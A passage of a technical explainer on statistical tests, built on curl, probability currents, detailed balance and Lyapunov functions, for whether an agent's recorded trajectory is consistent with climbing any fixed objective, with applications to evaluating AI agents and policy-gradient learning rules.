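# Testing whether an agent's observed behavior is consistent with climbing any objective

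## The question and the concepts it needs

An agent that climbs a fixed objective keeps moving toward states that score higher on it, so it should not circle through the same states indefinitely. An objective here is a single-valued function of the state, meaning that a state has the same score on every visit. Physicists who study living matter have built statistical tests that detect persistent circling in noisy records of motion. These tests can check whether a record of an agent's behavior is consistent with climbing any objective.

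Suppose an observer has a list of two walkers' positions, recorded once per second, but no map of the ground. One walker climbs a hill in fog, stumbling often, and ends up wandering near the top. The other walks lap after lap around a ring-shaped path. The observer can tell that the ring walker is not going uphill all the way, because a path that rose at every step would return to its starting point at a greater height, and that point has only one height. This argument rules out constant climbing on any possible landscape, so the observer doesn't need a map. The hill walker's record is consistent with a summit where the walker lingers. But a marble, which nobody would say has a goal, leaves much the same record when it settles at the bottom of a bowl.

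### States, drift and noise

The *state* is the description of agent and surroundings that the analyst chooses to record at one moment, as a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ or as a label. For a walker, two map coordinates will do. For a software agent the state might be the contents of its working folder, or the name of the subtask it is busy with. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states at successive times, $x(t_0), x(t_1), x(t_2), \dots$

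The usual model of a noisy trajectory splits the motion into a systematic part and a random part. Ronceray (2024), in *Learning dynamical models from stochastic trajectories*, writes it as

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x) + \sqrt{2D(x)}\,\xi(t),$$

where $\xi(t)$ is white noise, a stream of random kicks with no memory from one instant to the next. The *drift* $f(x)$ is the average velocity at the point $x$ once the kicks have averaged out. Physicists also call it the force field. The *diffusion matrix* $D(x)$ gives the size and direction of the kicks. Both are averages over short steps $\Delta x$ that start from $x$ and last a time $\Delta t$, in the limit of small $\Delta t$:

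$$f_i(x) = \frac{\langle \Delta x_i \rangle}{\Delta t}, \qquad D_{ij}(x) = \frac{\langle \Delta x_i\, \Delta x_j \rangle}{2\,\Delta t}.$$

The noise represents all the fast, numerous events that the observer does not track. Ronceray's examples include collisions with solvent molecules and individual trades in a market.

Over a short time $\Delta t$, noise moves the agent more than drift does, because the random part of a step grows with $\sqrt{\Delta t}$ and the systematic part with $\Delta t$. Frishman and Ronceray (2018), in *Learning force fields from stochastic trajectories*, work out how long an observer has to wait to see the drift in the simplest case, a constant drift of speed $F$ with equal noise $D$ in each of $d$ directions. Persistent motion starts to emerge once the record is longer than about $4dD/F^2$. For a walker on a plane who drifts at 0.1 metres per second, with noise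 of 1 square metre per second, that is 800 seconds. Halving the drift speed raises it to 3,200 seconds.

### Gradients, curl and closed paths

Let $h(x)$ be an objective, the height of the ground in the walkers' case. Its *gradient* is the list of its slopes along each coordinate,

$$\nabla h = \left(\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial h}{\partial x_d}\right),$$

and it points in the direction of steepest ascent. The strictest way to read "the agent climbs $h$" is that the drift equals the gradient, $f = \nabla h$, although an agent can also gain height steadily along a slanting route. Physicists prefer to write the same thing upside down, with a *potential* $V = -h$ that the system descends.

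The *curl* of the drift measures the mismatch between its cross-derivatives:

$$\omega_{ij} = \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_j}.$$

On a plane this is a single number at each point, positive where the flow turns anticlockwise. A gradient has zero curl everywhere. The derivation, which course notes from Wichita State University give in two lines, rests on the fact that the order of differentiation makes no difference for a smooth function. If $f_1 = \partial h/\partial x_1$ and $f_2 = \partial h/\partial x_2$, then

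$$\frac{\partial f_2}{\partial x_1} = \frac{\partial^2 h}{\partial x_1 \partial x_2} = \frac{\partial^2 h}{\partial x_2 \partial x_1} = \frac{\partial f_1}{\partial x_2}.$$

On a hillside, this means that a step east changes the northward slope by the same amount as an equal step north changes the eastward slope.

The other property of a gradient is the one that caught the ring walker. Add up the gradient along a path, counting only the part that points along the direction of travel, and each small step contributes the change in $h$ over that step. The contributions telescope, so the total is the height at the end minus the height at the start. On a closed path those are the same height, and therefore

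$$\oint \nabla h \cdot dr = 0.$$

Strang and Herman prove this with the chain rule in *Conservative Vector Fields*. They explain that, physically, this means gravity does no net work on a particle that returns to where it started.

A small example shows both properties failing together. The round hill $h = -\tfrac{k}{2}(x^2 + y^2)$ has gradient $(-kx, -ky)$, which pulls the walker toward the summit at the origin and has zero curl. Adding a steady sideways push $\omega(-y, x)$ makes the walker circle the summit while still being drawn to it. The curl becomes $2\omega$ at every point and the sum round a circle of radius $r$ becomes $2\pi\omega r^2$, so no landscape has these slopes.

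Zero curl at every point is still not quite enough to guarantee an objective. The standard counterexample is the field

$$f = \left(\frac{-y}{x^2+y^2},\ \frac{x}{x^2+y^2}\right)$$

on the plane with the origin removed. CUHK's *Lecture 14*, from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, shows that its cross-derivatives match everywhere it exists, and that its sum round the unit circle is nevertheless $2\pi$. Over any small patch the field is the gradient of an ordinary function, the compass angle around the origin. But the angle goes up by a full turn on each lap, so no single-valued version of it covers the whole region. The missing point is to blame. If the region has no holes, so that any closed loop can shrink to a point without leaving it, the sum round a loop equals the total curl inside the loop, and zero curl does imply an objective.

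This exception arises in practice when a walker never leaves the ring, because the record then has no data about the middle and the region it covers has a hole. The curl could be zero everywhere the walker went while the laps continued, so the analyst also has to add up the drift around the whole ring.

### Currents, balance and the arrow of time

Derivatives of a drift are hard to estimate from noisy data. It is often easier to count which way the traffic goes, and for that the theory needs a little probability. A trajectory is a *Markov process* if the present state is all one needs to predict the next:

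$$P(x_{n+1} \mid x_n, x_{n-1}, \dots) = P(x_{n+1} \mid x_n).$$

The *stationary distribution* $p$ is a set of probabilities over states that doesn't change over time. If the states are discrete and $P_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from $i$ to $j$, then $p_j = \sum_i p_i P_{ij}$. In a long enough record, $p_i$ is the fraction of time spent in state $i$.

A distribution can stand still while individual trajectories keep flowing through it. Chakraborty (2026), in *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*, gives the example of water pumped through a pipe: density and speed at each point stay constant, and the water moves all the same. The *probability current* measures this net flow. Between two separate states, and for continuous ones, it is

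$$J_{ij} = p_i P_{ij} - p_j P_{ji}, \qquad J_i(x) = f_i\,p - \sum_j \frac{\partial}{\partial x_j}\left(D_{ij}\,p\right).$$

In the continuous formula, the first term is the flow carried by the drift, and the subtracted term is the spreading of trajectories from crowded places to emptier ones. Stationarity requires only that as much flows into each place as flows out. *Detailed balance* is stricter and requires every transition to be as frequent as its reverse, $p_i P_{ij} = p_j P_{ji}$, so no current flows anywhere.

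Suppose an agent moves among three rooms, going clockwise with probability 0.8 and anticlockwise with probability 0.2. It spends a third of its time in each room, yet each doorway has a net clockwise flow of $(0.8 - 0.2)/3 = 0.2$ crossings per step. The hill walker with the sideways push is the continuous version. With equal noise in both directions, the walker's positions form the same bell-shaped cloud around the summit whatever the value of $\omega$, including zero. A heat map of where the walker spends time therefore cannot reveal the push, but the current $J = \omega(-y, x)\,p$ does.

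The relation between the current and the gradient depends on the noise. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Expert and colleagues (2024) point out in *Decomposing force fields as flows on graphs reconstructed from stochastic trajectories* that when the noise is the same in all directions and at all places, detailed balance holds if and only if the drift is a gradient. With unequal noise, detailed balance can fail even when the drift is a gradient. Gnesotto, Mura and colleagues (2017) discuss an example in *Broken detailed balance and non-equilibrium dynamics in living systems*, in which two beads are joined by springs and one sits in a hotter bath than the other. The spring forces come from a potential, but a current still circulates.

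Detailed balance as written above suits positions and other quantities that keep their value when time is reversed, but velocities change sign. For example, a ball rolling back and forth in a bowl traces loops in a plot of velocity against position, even though gravity has a potential. Chakraborty handles this by splitting the current into a reversible and an irreversible part. Detailed balance then requires only that the irreversible part vanish.

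*Entropy production* puts a single number on the departure from balance. It is the rate at which a trajectory becomes distinguishable from the same trajectory played backwards. Da Costa and Pavliotis (2022), in *The entropy production of stationary diffusions*, define it for a stationary process as

$$e_p = \frac{1}{T}\left\langle \log \frac{P(\text{path})}{P(\text{path reversed})} \right\rangle,$$

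the average log-ratio of the probabilities of a path and its reversal, per unit of time. For continuous states it can also be computed from the current, as the average of $v \cdot D^{-1} v$ with $v = J/p$. The three-room agent produces $0.6 \log 4 \approx 0.83$ units per step, and the pushed walker $2\omega^2/k$ per unit of time. The name comes from thermodynamics: in a system kept at a fixed temperature, the quantity is the heat given off divided by that temperature. For other systems, Frishman and Ronceray note, it measures irreversibility and nothing more, which is how one has to read it for software.

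### Why a line can never fail

If the state is a single number on a line, there is always an objective. Choose any starting point $a$ and set

$$h(x) = \int_a^x f(u)\,du.$$

By construction, the slope of this function is the drift. An agent that moves toward 3 from both sides is climbing a peak at 3, and one that keeps moving right is climbing a function that keeps rising. Strang and Herman note that every continuous function of one variable has an antiderivative, but a continuous vector field in several variables may not.

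Looking for a current does not help either. A continuous trajectory on a line that crosses a point from left to right has to cross back before it can do so again, so the numbers of rightward and leftward crossings never differ by more than one. Chakraborty reaches the same conclusion from the formula. A stationary current in one dimension must be the same everywhere, and it is zero at the ends of the line, so it is zero throughout.

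Spinney and Ford (2012), in *Fluctuation relations*, observe that on a line between two reflecting walls, any force acts as if it came from a potential, because the work it does depends only on where the particle starts and stops. On a ring, a constant force does more work with every lap, so it cannot come from a potential. The same distinction applies to hops between discrete sites. *Acceleration of convergence to equilibrium in Markov chains by breaking detailed balance* (2016) reports that detailed balance must hold on a finite strip with reflecting ends but can fail on a circle. An evaluator who reduces an agent's behavior to a single progress score that moves smoothly between 0 and 100 has therefore guaranteed a pass before looking at any data.

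### Policies and rewards

In research on artificial agents, a *Markov decision process* consists of states $s$, actions $a$, probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward and a discount factor. The *reward* $R(s, a)$ is a number the agent receives at each step. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy maximises the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)$.

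Once the policy is fixed, the actions average out and leave an ordinary Markov process on the states:

$$P_\pi(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s, a).$$

Currents, detailed balance and entropy production all apply to $P_\pi$. As the formula shows, however, $P_\pi$ mixes the agent's choices with the workings of its surroundings, which limits what these quantities can reveal about the agent. For example, a passenger asleep on a circular railway line has a strong current but makes no choices. A reward also differs from an objective in the sense used here, because an agent can collect the same reward again on every lap.

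### What the test can reject

The null hypothesis, the claim that the data could refute, is that some objective exists. One precise version is that, for this choice of state, the drift is the gradient of some single-valued function that stayed fixed throughout the recording. Unusually, this hypothesis names no particular objective, but it is testable because any such gradient sums to zero around every closed path. If the drift's sum around even one loop is reliably different from zero, that rules out every candidate objective, including those nobody has thought of.

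The word "reliably" matters because, as Gnesotto and colleagues warn, even a system in perfect equilibrium will show apparent currents in a finite record. An estimate of those currents without error bars therefore cannot rule out equilibrium.

A rejection also applies only to the version of the hypothesis that was tested. The objective may have changed halfway through, or the state may have left out something the agent cares about. For example, a walker might spend all day carrying water from a well to a tank by one path and returning by another. The walker's position traces a repeated loop, but if the state also includes the tank's water level, the path no longer closes, because each round trip leaves the tank fuller. The rejection is correct for objectives that depend on position alone, but it does not show that the walker had no objective.

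A pass is even weaker evidence. A walker who staggers with no drift passes, with flat ground as the objective, and so does the marble. Even when the data are good enough to reconstruct $h$, it describes the joint motion of the agent and its surroundings, and many different rewards can produce the same behavior. A current may also be hidden. *Identification and quantification of irreversibility in stochastic systems* (Ghosal and Bisker, 2026) gives the example of a living cell, where a microscope can be used to count the copies of a protein but not to tell whether the gene for it is switched on. When some transitions are hidden, a driven system can look like one at equilibrium.

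Biophysicists developed these tools to tell whether the jitter of a cell's parts is driven by fuel-burning molecular motors or by heat alone. Older methods required poking the cell and measuring its response, but Gnesotto and colleagues describe how to do it from video. Primary cilia, hair-like sensors on the surface of kidney cells, appear to sway at random, but their trajectories circulate in a plot of angle against curvature. Biophysicists take this circulation as a sign that energy is driving the motion. It would be odd to take it as a sign of purposelessness, because a swimming cell's flagellum beats in the same kind of cycle, and that beating moves the cell.

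People who evaluate AI agents usually have long logs of what an agent did but no trustworthy statement of what it was trying to achieve, so a test that doesn't require guessing the goal is attractive. Some have begun to use the physics directly. *Detailed balance in large language model-driven agents* (2025) proposes that a potential function underlies the moves these agents make from state to state, and estimates it by finding the function that the observed transitions violate least. This recovers the potential if detailed balance holds, but the procedure still returns a best-fitting ordering of states if it doesn't.

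## Which claim to test: an exact gradient, steady ascent, or no net current

The statement that an agent climbs an objective can mean three different things, and a single record can refute one of them without touching the others:

- *Exact gradient*: the drift equals the slope of some function, $f = \nabla h$.
- *Steady ascent*: some function rises all along the path of the drift, so that $f \cdot \nabla h > 0$ wherever the drift is not zero.
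- *No net current*: the noisy process obeys detailed balance, so that $J = 0$ everywhere.

If $f$ is exactly the gradient of $h$, the agent ascends $h$ steadily, because $f \cdot \nabla h = |f|^2$. Steady ascent does not imply an exact gradient, and whether either property goes together with the absence of a net current depends on the noise. People who say that an agent has a goal usually mean something like steady ascent, while biophysicists mostly test for a current.

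Mathematicians usually describe steady ascent as descent, using a *strict Lyapunov function*. This is a function $L$ that decreases along the motion wherever the system is still moving, so the system climbs the objective $h = -L$. The definition does not require the system to move in the steepest direction.

### The spiral

The walker with a steady sideways push, met earlier, shows the gap between a gradient and an ascent. With the pull toward the summit set to 1, the drift is

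$$f = (-x_1 - w x_2,\; -x_2 + w x_1).$$

Its curl is $2w$, so it is not a gradient unless $w = 0$. But consider half the squared distance to the centre, $L = \tfrac12(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$. Along the path of the drift,

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = x_1 f_1 + x_2 f_2 = -(x_1^2 + x_2^2) = -2L.$$

The terms in $w$ cancel, so the walker gets closer to the summit at every moment, and the strength of the sideways push doesn't affect the rate. At $w = 10$, a lap takes about 0.63 time units and the distance to the summit shrinks by 47% on each lap. At $w = 0.5$, a lap takes 12.6 time units and the distance shrinks by a factor of nearly 300,000, so nobody would notice the turning.

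Curl in the drift does not rule out steady ascent, and neither does a non-zero sum around a loop. The drift pushes forward at every point of a circle around the summit, but the walker never follows that circle because the drift also carries it inward.

With noise, random kicks keep knocking the walker off the summit, so the record shows persistent rotation even though the agent's drift points uphill everywhere. Plotting the walker's height against time would not show the climbing either. With unit noise in each direction, $-L$ changes at an average rate of $r^2 - 2$, which is positive far from the summit and negative within a distance of $\sqrt2$, where most kicks lead downhill. In the long run these gains and losses cancel, because the average of any function stays constant in a stationary process. For a noisy agent, steady ascent is therefore a claim about the drift, and testing it requires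 estimating the drift from the data.

### Closed orbits and detours

Steady ascent does fail when the drift's own path closes. Consider a walker who is drawn to a ring of radius 1 and then keeps circling it:

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = r(1 - r^2), \qquad \frac{d\theta}{dt} = 1.$$

On the ring, the drift returns the walker to the same point every $2\pi$ time units, so no function of position can keep increasing along its path.

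The failure occurs only on the ring, however. The function $L = \tfrac14(r^2 - 1)^2$ changes at the rate $-r^2(1 - r^2)^2$, so it falls everywhere except at the centre, where the drift is zero, and on the ring, where it stays constant. *The Fundamental Theorem of Dynamical Systems* (Lewis, 2025) surveys a general result of this kind that goes back to Charles Conley in 1978. A state is called recurrent if the system can return to it with the help of arbitrarily small errors. The result is that there is always a function that falls along every trajectory outside the recurrent states and stays constant along trajectories within them. An agent that settles into a routine and repeats it forever is therefore always climbing something on the way in, and only the routine can count as evidence against ascent.

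A detour should be interpreted differently from a closed orbit. *Gradient Descent as Loss Landscape Navigation* (Vastola, Gershman and Rajan, 2025) models a learner that tries to keep its *loss*, a score to be lowered, small over its whole path without moving too fast. When the learner looks only a short way ahead, the best rule is gradient descent. When it looks further ahead in a landscape with two valleys, the best path can leave the shallower valley and cross the ridge to settle in the deeper one, so the loss rises for a while. The paper also considers surroundings that carry the learner round in circles, where resisting is penalised and the best path is a spiral. A temporary rise in loss or a curl therefore does not show that the learner was not optimising a fixed loss.

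Steady ascent can absorb the setback by a change of function. Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, require only that the loss be lower after some fixed time $m$ than it was before. The average of the loss over the coming $m$ time units then falls steadily:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left[\frac1m \int_t^{t+m} L(s)\,ds\right] = \frac{L(t+m) - L(t)}{m} < 0.$$

In a deterministic system with fixed rules, the present state determines the next $m$ time units, so this average is a function of the state. It is a legitimate objective, although not the one the analyst started with. Averaging cannot produce an objective that keeps rising around a closed orbit, because the average also returns to its old value after one lap.

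### Every ascent is a gradient in some metric

Which uphill direction is steepest depends on how one measures distance. On a map whose north-south scale is stretched, the direction that gains the most height per centimetre of paper differs from the direction that gains the most height per metre of ground. A *metric* specifies how distance is measured. It is a symmetric matrix $M$ that assigns to each small step $a$ the squared length $a^\top M a$, which is positive for every nonzero step. The direction of steepest ascent in this metric is $M^{-1}\nabla h$, which machine-learning researchers call the *natural gradient*.

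Shoji and colleagues prove that any update that improves a score is a natural gradient step for a suitable metric. Write $g$ for the update, which here is the drift, and $y = \nabla h$ for the ordinary gradient. Improvement means that $y^\top g > 0$. Now choose vectors $u_1, \dots, u_{d-1}$ that span all the directions perpendicular to $g$, and set

$$M = \frac{y y^\top}{y^\top g} + \sum_{i=1}^{d-1} u_i u_i^\top.$$

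Multiplying $M$ by $g$ removes the sum, because every $u_i$ is perpendicular to $g$, and the first term gives $y\,(y^\top g)/(y^\top g) = y$. So $Mg = \nabla h$, or $g = M^{-1}\nabla h$. The matrix is a valid metric because $a^\top M a$ is a sum of squares that is zero only when $a = 0$. Any non-zero $a$ that made it zero would be perpendicular to every $u_i$, hence parallel to $g$, and also perpendicular to $y$, which is impossible when $y^\top g > 0$. They also show that every metric satisfying $Mg = \nabla h$ has this form, and extend the result to sufficiently small discrete steps and to the average of random steps. Bárta, Chill and Fašangová had already proved the continuous-time version in *Every ordinary differential equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system* (2012).

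How far the metric has to depart from ordinary distance is a measure of how indirectly the agent climbs. The *condition number* $\kappa$ of a metric is the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest, and it equals 1 when the metric treats all directions alike. If $\psi$ is the angle between the drift and the gradient, the smallest condition number that any suitable metric can have is

$$\kappa = \frac{1 + |\sin\psi|}{1 - |\sin\psi|}.$$

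For the spiral, the sideways part of the drift is $w$ times the uphill part at every point, so $\tan\psi = w$ and $\sin\psi = w/\sqrt{1 + w^2}$. With $w = 0.5$ the angle is about 27 degrees, $\sin\psi \approx 0.447$, and $\kappa \approx 1.447/0.553 \approx 2.6$. At the point $(1, 0)$, where the drift is $(-1, 0.5)$ and the gradient of $-L$ is $(-1, 0)$, the best metric is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M\begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

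The condition number rises to 18 at $w = 2$ and to about 400 at $w = 10$. It grows without limit as the drift approaches a right angle to the gradient.

Shoji and colleagues take their theorem to support the idea that the gradient is fundamental to all learning. For testing, however, the claim that the drift is a gradient in some metric excludes only what steady ascent already excludes, because the recipe builds the metric from the drift itself. A curl test is informative only if the analyst fixes the metric beforehand.

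In one of their numerical examples, they take a linear drift $f = Ax$ that settles to a point and find a function $x^\top P x$ that always falls by solving $PA + A^\top P = -I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. A suitable $P$ exists for every such drift. (For the spiral it is $P = \tfrac12 I$, which again gives half the squared distance.) An analyst who summarises an agent's behavior with a stable linear model is therefore guaranteed to find steady ascent, just as one who reduces it to a single number on a line is guaranteed to find an objective.

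### When one smooth metric works everywhere

The metric for the spiral changes with the compass direction. East of the summit it is the matrix above; north of it, the same recipe gives

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.4 \\ -0.4 & 1.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both matrices hold at any distance from the centre, however small, so the metric cannot take a single value at the centre.

Brooks and Maas (2024), in *Characterisation of gradient flows for a given functional*, work out when one smooth metric covers the whole landscape, resting point included. Suppose that $L$ has a single minimum and curves upward there in every direction, and that $L$ and the drift are smooth enough to have convergent power series near it. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of $L$ at the minimum, and let the drift near it be $f \approx -Bx$. A smooth metric exists exactly when $L$ falls everywhere else, the drift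 vanishes at the minimum, and the product $HB$ is symmetric and positive. The first two conditions amount to steady ascent. The condition on $HB$ is the new one, and the spiral violates it, since $H = I$ and

$$HB = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & w \\ -w & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The curvature assumption also matters. Brooks and Maas give an example with the flat-bottomed function $\tfrac14|x|^4$ and a drift that always points 45 degrees away from steepest descent. $H$ and $B$ are both zero, so the requirement on them is trivial and all three conditions hold, yet no continuous metric exists.

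Choosing a different $L$ for the spiral would not produce a metric that works at the resting point. Bárta shows why in *Every evolution equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system*. If a metric $M$ worked there, $B$ would equal $M^{-1}H$, the product of a positive definite symmetric matrix and a symmetric matrix. Such a product has only real eigenvalues, but the spiral's are $1 \pm iw$. Winding into a resting point therefore rules out a gradient for every twice-differentiable $L$ and every continuous metric that includes that point, but it does not rule out steady ascent.

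Something similar holds for a walker who hops at random among a finite set of rooms. Let $\mu$ be the probabilities of finding the walker in each room now, and $\pi$ the stationary probabilities. The relative entropy $\sum_x \mu_x \log(\mu_x/\pi_x)$, which measures how far $\mu$ is from $\pi$, falls over time whether or not the hops obey detailed balance. Brooks and Maas recount results by several mathematicians, together showing that $\mu$ follows the steepest descent of this function, in some smooth metric, exactly when detailed balance holds. If the walker favours clockwise doorways, for example, detailed balance fails, so $\mu$ approaches $\pi$ steadily but not by steepest descent.

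### The metric in the noise

For continuous states, the noise picks out a metric without any help from the analyst. Suppose that the diffusion matrix $D$ is the same everywhere. The current is then $J = f p - D\nabla p$, and setting it to zero and dividing by $p$ gives

$$D^{-1} f = \nabla \log p.$$

Conversely, if $D^{-1}f$ is the gradient of some function $\phi$, then the distribution proportional to $e^{\phi}$ carries no current, provided its total can be scaled to 1. So detailed balance holds exactly when $D^{-1}f$ is a gradient, a criterion that *A Theoretical Review of Area Production Rates as Test Statistics* (2024) uses as its starting point for linear processes. (If the noise varies from place to place, one first has to subtract $\sum_j \partial D_{ij}/\partial x_j$ from each component of the drift.)

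With no net current, the drift is $f = D\nabla\log p$, where $p$ is how often the agent visits each place. This is a natural gradient step on $\log p$ with the metric $M = D^{-1}$. A step is short in this metric if random kicks often produce it. No net current therefore implies steady ascent of $\log p$, since $f \cdot \nabla\log p$ is positive wherever the drift is not zero.

*Entropy Production and Reversibility Criteria for Stochastic Evolution Equations* (2026) proves that four conditions are equivalent for a broad class of noisy equations: there is no net current, entropy production is zero, the drift satisfies a gradient condition, and a stationary trajectory has the same statistics forwards and backwards. A tester can therefore use whichever condition can be checked with the available data.

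For a linear drift $f = -Bx$, the condition for no net current becomes $BD = DB^\top$, as Godrèche and Luck (2018) explain in *Characterising the nonequilibrium stationary states of Ornstein-Uhlenbeck processes*. With $d$ variables this amounts to $d(d-1)/2$ scalar equations, so a description of an agent in two variables has to satisfy one equation, and a description in ten variables has to satisfy 45. *A Theoretical Review of Area Production Rates as Test Statistics* points out that almost all linear processes fail the condition. Given enough data, a test for a current will therefore reject the claim of no net current for nearly any agent, and the rejection means little without the size of the current.

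### Two examples with unequal noise

With equal noise in all directions, $D^{-1}f$ is just $f$ divided by a constant, and exact gradient and no net current come to the same thing. Unequal noise separates them in both directions. Let

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad D = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix},$$

so that north-south kicks have three times the variance of east-west ones. For two variables with uncorrelated noise, Godrèche and Luck's formula for the entropy production reduces to

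$$e_p = \frac{(B_{21}D_{11} - B_{12}D_{22})^2}{(B_{11} + B_{22})\,D_{11}D_{22}}.$$

**A gradient with a current.** The drift $f = -Kx$ is the gradient of the hill $h = -(x_1^2 + x_1x_2 + x_2^2)$. Its cross-derivatives are both $-1$ and its curl is zero. But

$$D^{-1}K = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1/3 & 2/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

is not symmetric, so $D^{-1}f$ is not a gradient, and a current flows. The entropy production is $(1 - 3)^2/(4 \times 3) = 1/3$ per unit of time.

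The current comes from the shape of the hill combined with unequal noise. A gentle ridge runs from north-west to south-east through the summit. If a kick to the north puts the walker at, say, $(0, 1)$, the drift $(-1, -2)$ carries it back south but also west, toward the ridge. After a kick to the south, the walker drifts back north and east. Both turns are anticlockwise. Kicks to the east and west produce clockwise turns in the same way. With equal noise the two kinds of turn would cancel, but here the north-south kicks are stronger, so the net flow goes anticlockwise round the summit about once every 13 time units.

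Physicists call this system the *Brownian gyrator*. Filliger and Reimann proposed it in *The Brownian gyrator* (2007) as a minimal heat engine in which a particle is in contact with two heat baths at different temperatures. *Electrical Autonomous Brownian Gyrator* (2017) describes a version built from two coupled circuits, whose voltages correspond to the particle's coordinates. The voltages hardly circulated when both circuits were at 296 kelvin, but they circulated about the origin when one was at 120 kelvin, even though the potential was the same.

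**A curl without a current.** Now let the walker respond three times as strongly to north-south slopes as to east-west ones, in proportion to the noise. The drift is

$$f = -DKx = (-2x_1 - x_2,\; -3x_1 - 6x_2),$$

with curl $-3 - (-1) = -2$. It is not the gradient of anything, and its sum round a circle of radius 1 is $-2\pi$. Yet $D^{-1}f = -Kx$ is the gradient of the same hill $h$ as before, so detailed balance holds. In the formula, the numerator becomes $(3 \times 1 - 1 \times 3)^2 = 0$. A test for a current would pass this agent and a test for curl would reject it.

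The two drifts differ by the force $(0, -2x_1 - 4x_2)$, which has curl $-2$, so no potential can produce it. Adding this force stops the current. Chor, Godec and Raz (2026) show in *Hamiltonian curl-forces in systems coupled to multiple thermal reservoirs* that a suitable force of this type can bring any system with several heat baths into equilibrium.

They also show that unequal noise and a sideways push are two descriptions of the same process. If $x_2$ is measured in units $\sqrt3$ times as large, the noise in the first example becomes equal in both directions and the drift acquires a curl of $2/\sqrt3 \approx 1.15$. Whether a drift is an exact gradient therefore depends on the units of the coordinates, but whether it steadily ascends an objective does not, because changing units leaves the objective's value at each state the same. Godrèche and Luck confirm that the entropy production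 does not change either. For positions in space, metres in every direction are a natural choice. For a software agent whose state consists of money spent and files edited, there is no natural way to scale one against the other, and an analyst could create or remove a curl by switching from dollars to cents. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues avoid the problem by rescaling the coordinates with $D^{-1/2}$, which equalises the noise, before they separate the rotating part of the drift from the rest.

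That rescaling makes the curl test a test for a current. In a fluid at uniform temperature, a particle that moves more easily in some direction also gets stronger random kicks in that direction, so a force from a potential produces no current, and a current shows that the force doesn't come from a potential. Nothing ties an AI agent's randomness to its responsiveness in this way. An agent that explores widely along one dimension of a task and corrects itself quickly along another can therefore have a current even while it climbs an objective.

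### Which observation refutes which claim

The table applies when the noise does not vary from place to place and the agent's rules stay fixed. "Equal noise" means the noise has the same strength in all directions.

| Observation | Refutes an exact gradient? | Refutes steady ascent? | Refutes no net current? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drift has a non-zero curl, or a non-zero sum round a loop | Yes, in the units used | No (the spiral) | Only with equal noise (counterexample: $-DKx$) |
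| The drift's path winds into a resting point, with complex eigenvalues there | Yes, in any units | No (the spiral) | Yes |
| The drift's own path closes on itself | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A stationary noisy record carries a current | Only with equal noise (counterexample: $-Kx$) | No (the spiral with noise) | Yes |

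## When the learning rule is known: checking the cross-derivatives directly

During training, the state that changes is the agent's parameters, the numbers that determine its policy. The learning rule is a formula for how these numbers change, and the drift is the average of that change over the randomness of training. Because the rule is known, we don't have to estimate the drift from noisy data. We can test whether the drift is the gradient of any objective by differentiating its formula and comparing the cross-derivatives.

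### A policy gradient that is not a gradient

*Policy-gradient methods* adjust the parameters $\theta$ to raise the expected discounted return $h(\theta)$, the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t R_t$. Let $Q(S_t, A_t)$ be the discounted return, counted from time $t$, that the agent can expect after taking action $A_t$ in state $S_t$. The correct gradient is

$$\nabla h(\theta) = \left\langle \sum_t \gamma^t\, Q(S_t, A_t)\, \nabla \log \pi(A_t \mid S_t) \right\rangle.$$

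The discount factor enters twice, once inside $Q$ and once as the outer factor $\gamma^t$, which gives later decisions less weight. Many implementations drop the outer factor and follow

$$F(\theta) = \left\langle \sum_t Q(S_t, A_t)\, \nabla \log \pi(A_t \mid S_t) \right\rangle.$$

Nota and Thomas (2020) proved in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that $F$ is not, in general, the gradient of any function.

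Their counterexample has two states. In state 1 the agent either continues to state 2 or quits, and in state 2 it either takes a reward of 1 or quits with nothing. It continues with probability $\sigma(a)$ and takes the reward with probability $\sigma(b)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$ is the sigmoid function and $a$ and $b$ are the two parameters. Continuing is worth $\gamma\sigma(b)$ and quitting is worth nothing, so state 1 contributes $\gamma\sigma(b)\,\sigma'(a)$ to the update of $a$. The agent reaches state 2 with probability $\sigma(a)$, and taking the reward there is worth 1. The update is therefore

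$$F_a = \gamma\,\sigma'(a)\,\sigma(b), \qquad F_b = \sigma(a)\,\sigma'(b).$$

With the outer factor in place, $F_b$ would also carry a $\gamma$, and the pair would be the gradient of $\gamma\sigma(a)\sigma(b)$. Without it, the cross-derivatives differ by

$$\frac{\partial F_b}{\partial a} - \frac{\partial F_a}{\partial b} = (1 - \gamma)\,\sigma'(a)\,\sigma'(b).$$

At $a = b = 0$ both slopes $\sigma'$ equal $1/4$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the cross-derivatives are 0.0625 and 0.05625, so they differ by 0.00625. This difference is positive for every $a$ and $b$ whenever $\gamma < 1$, so the update is not the gradient of any objective on any region of parameter space, however small.

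The agent still learns the task. Both components of $F$ are positive for $\gamma > 0$, so every small update raises $\sigma(a)\sigma(b)$, the probability of getting the reward. $F$ is a gradient step on that probability once $a$ is rescaled.

Nota and Thomas trace the mismatch to a general identity. Let $V(s)$ be the expected discounted return from state $s$. Then

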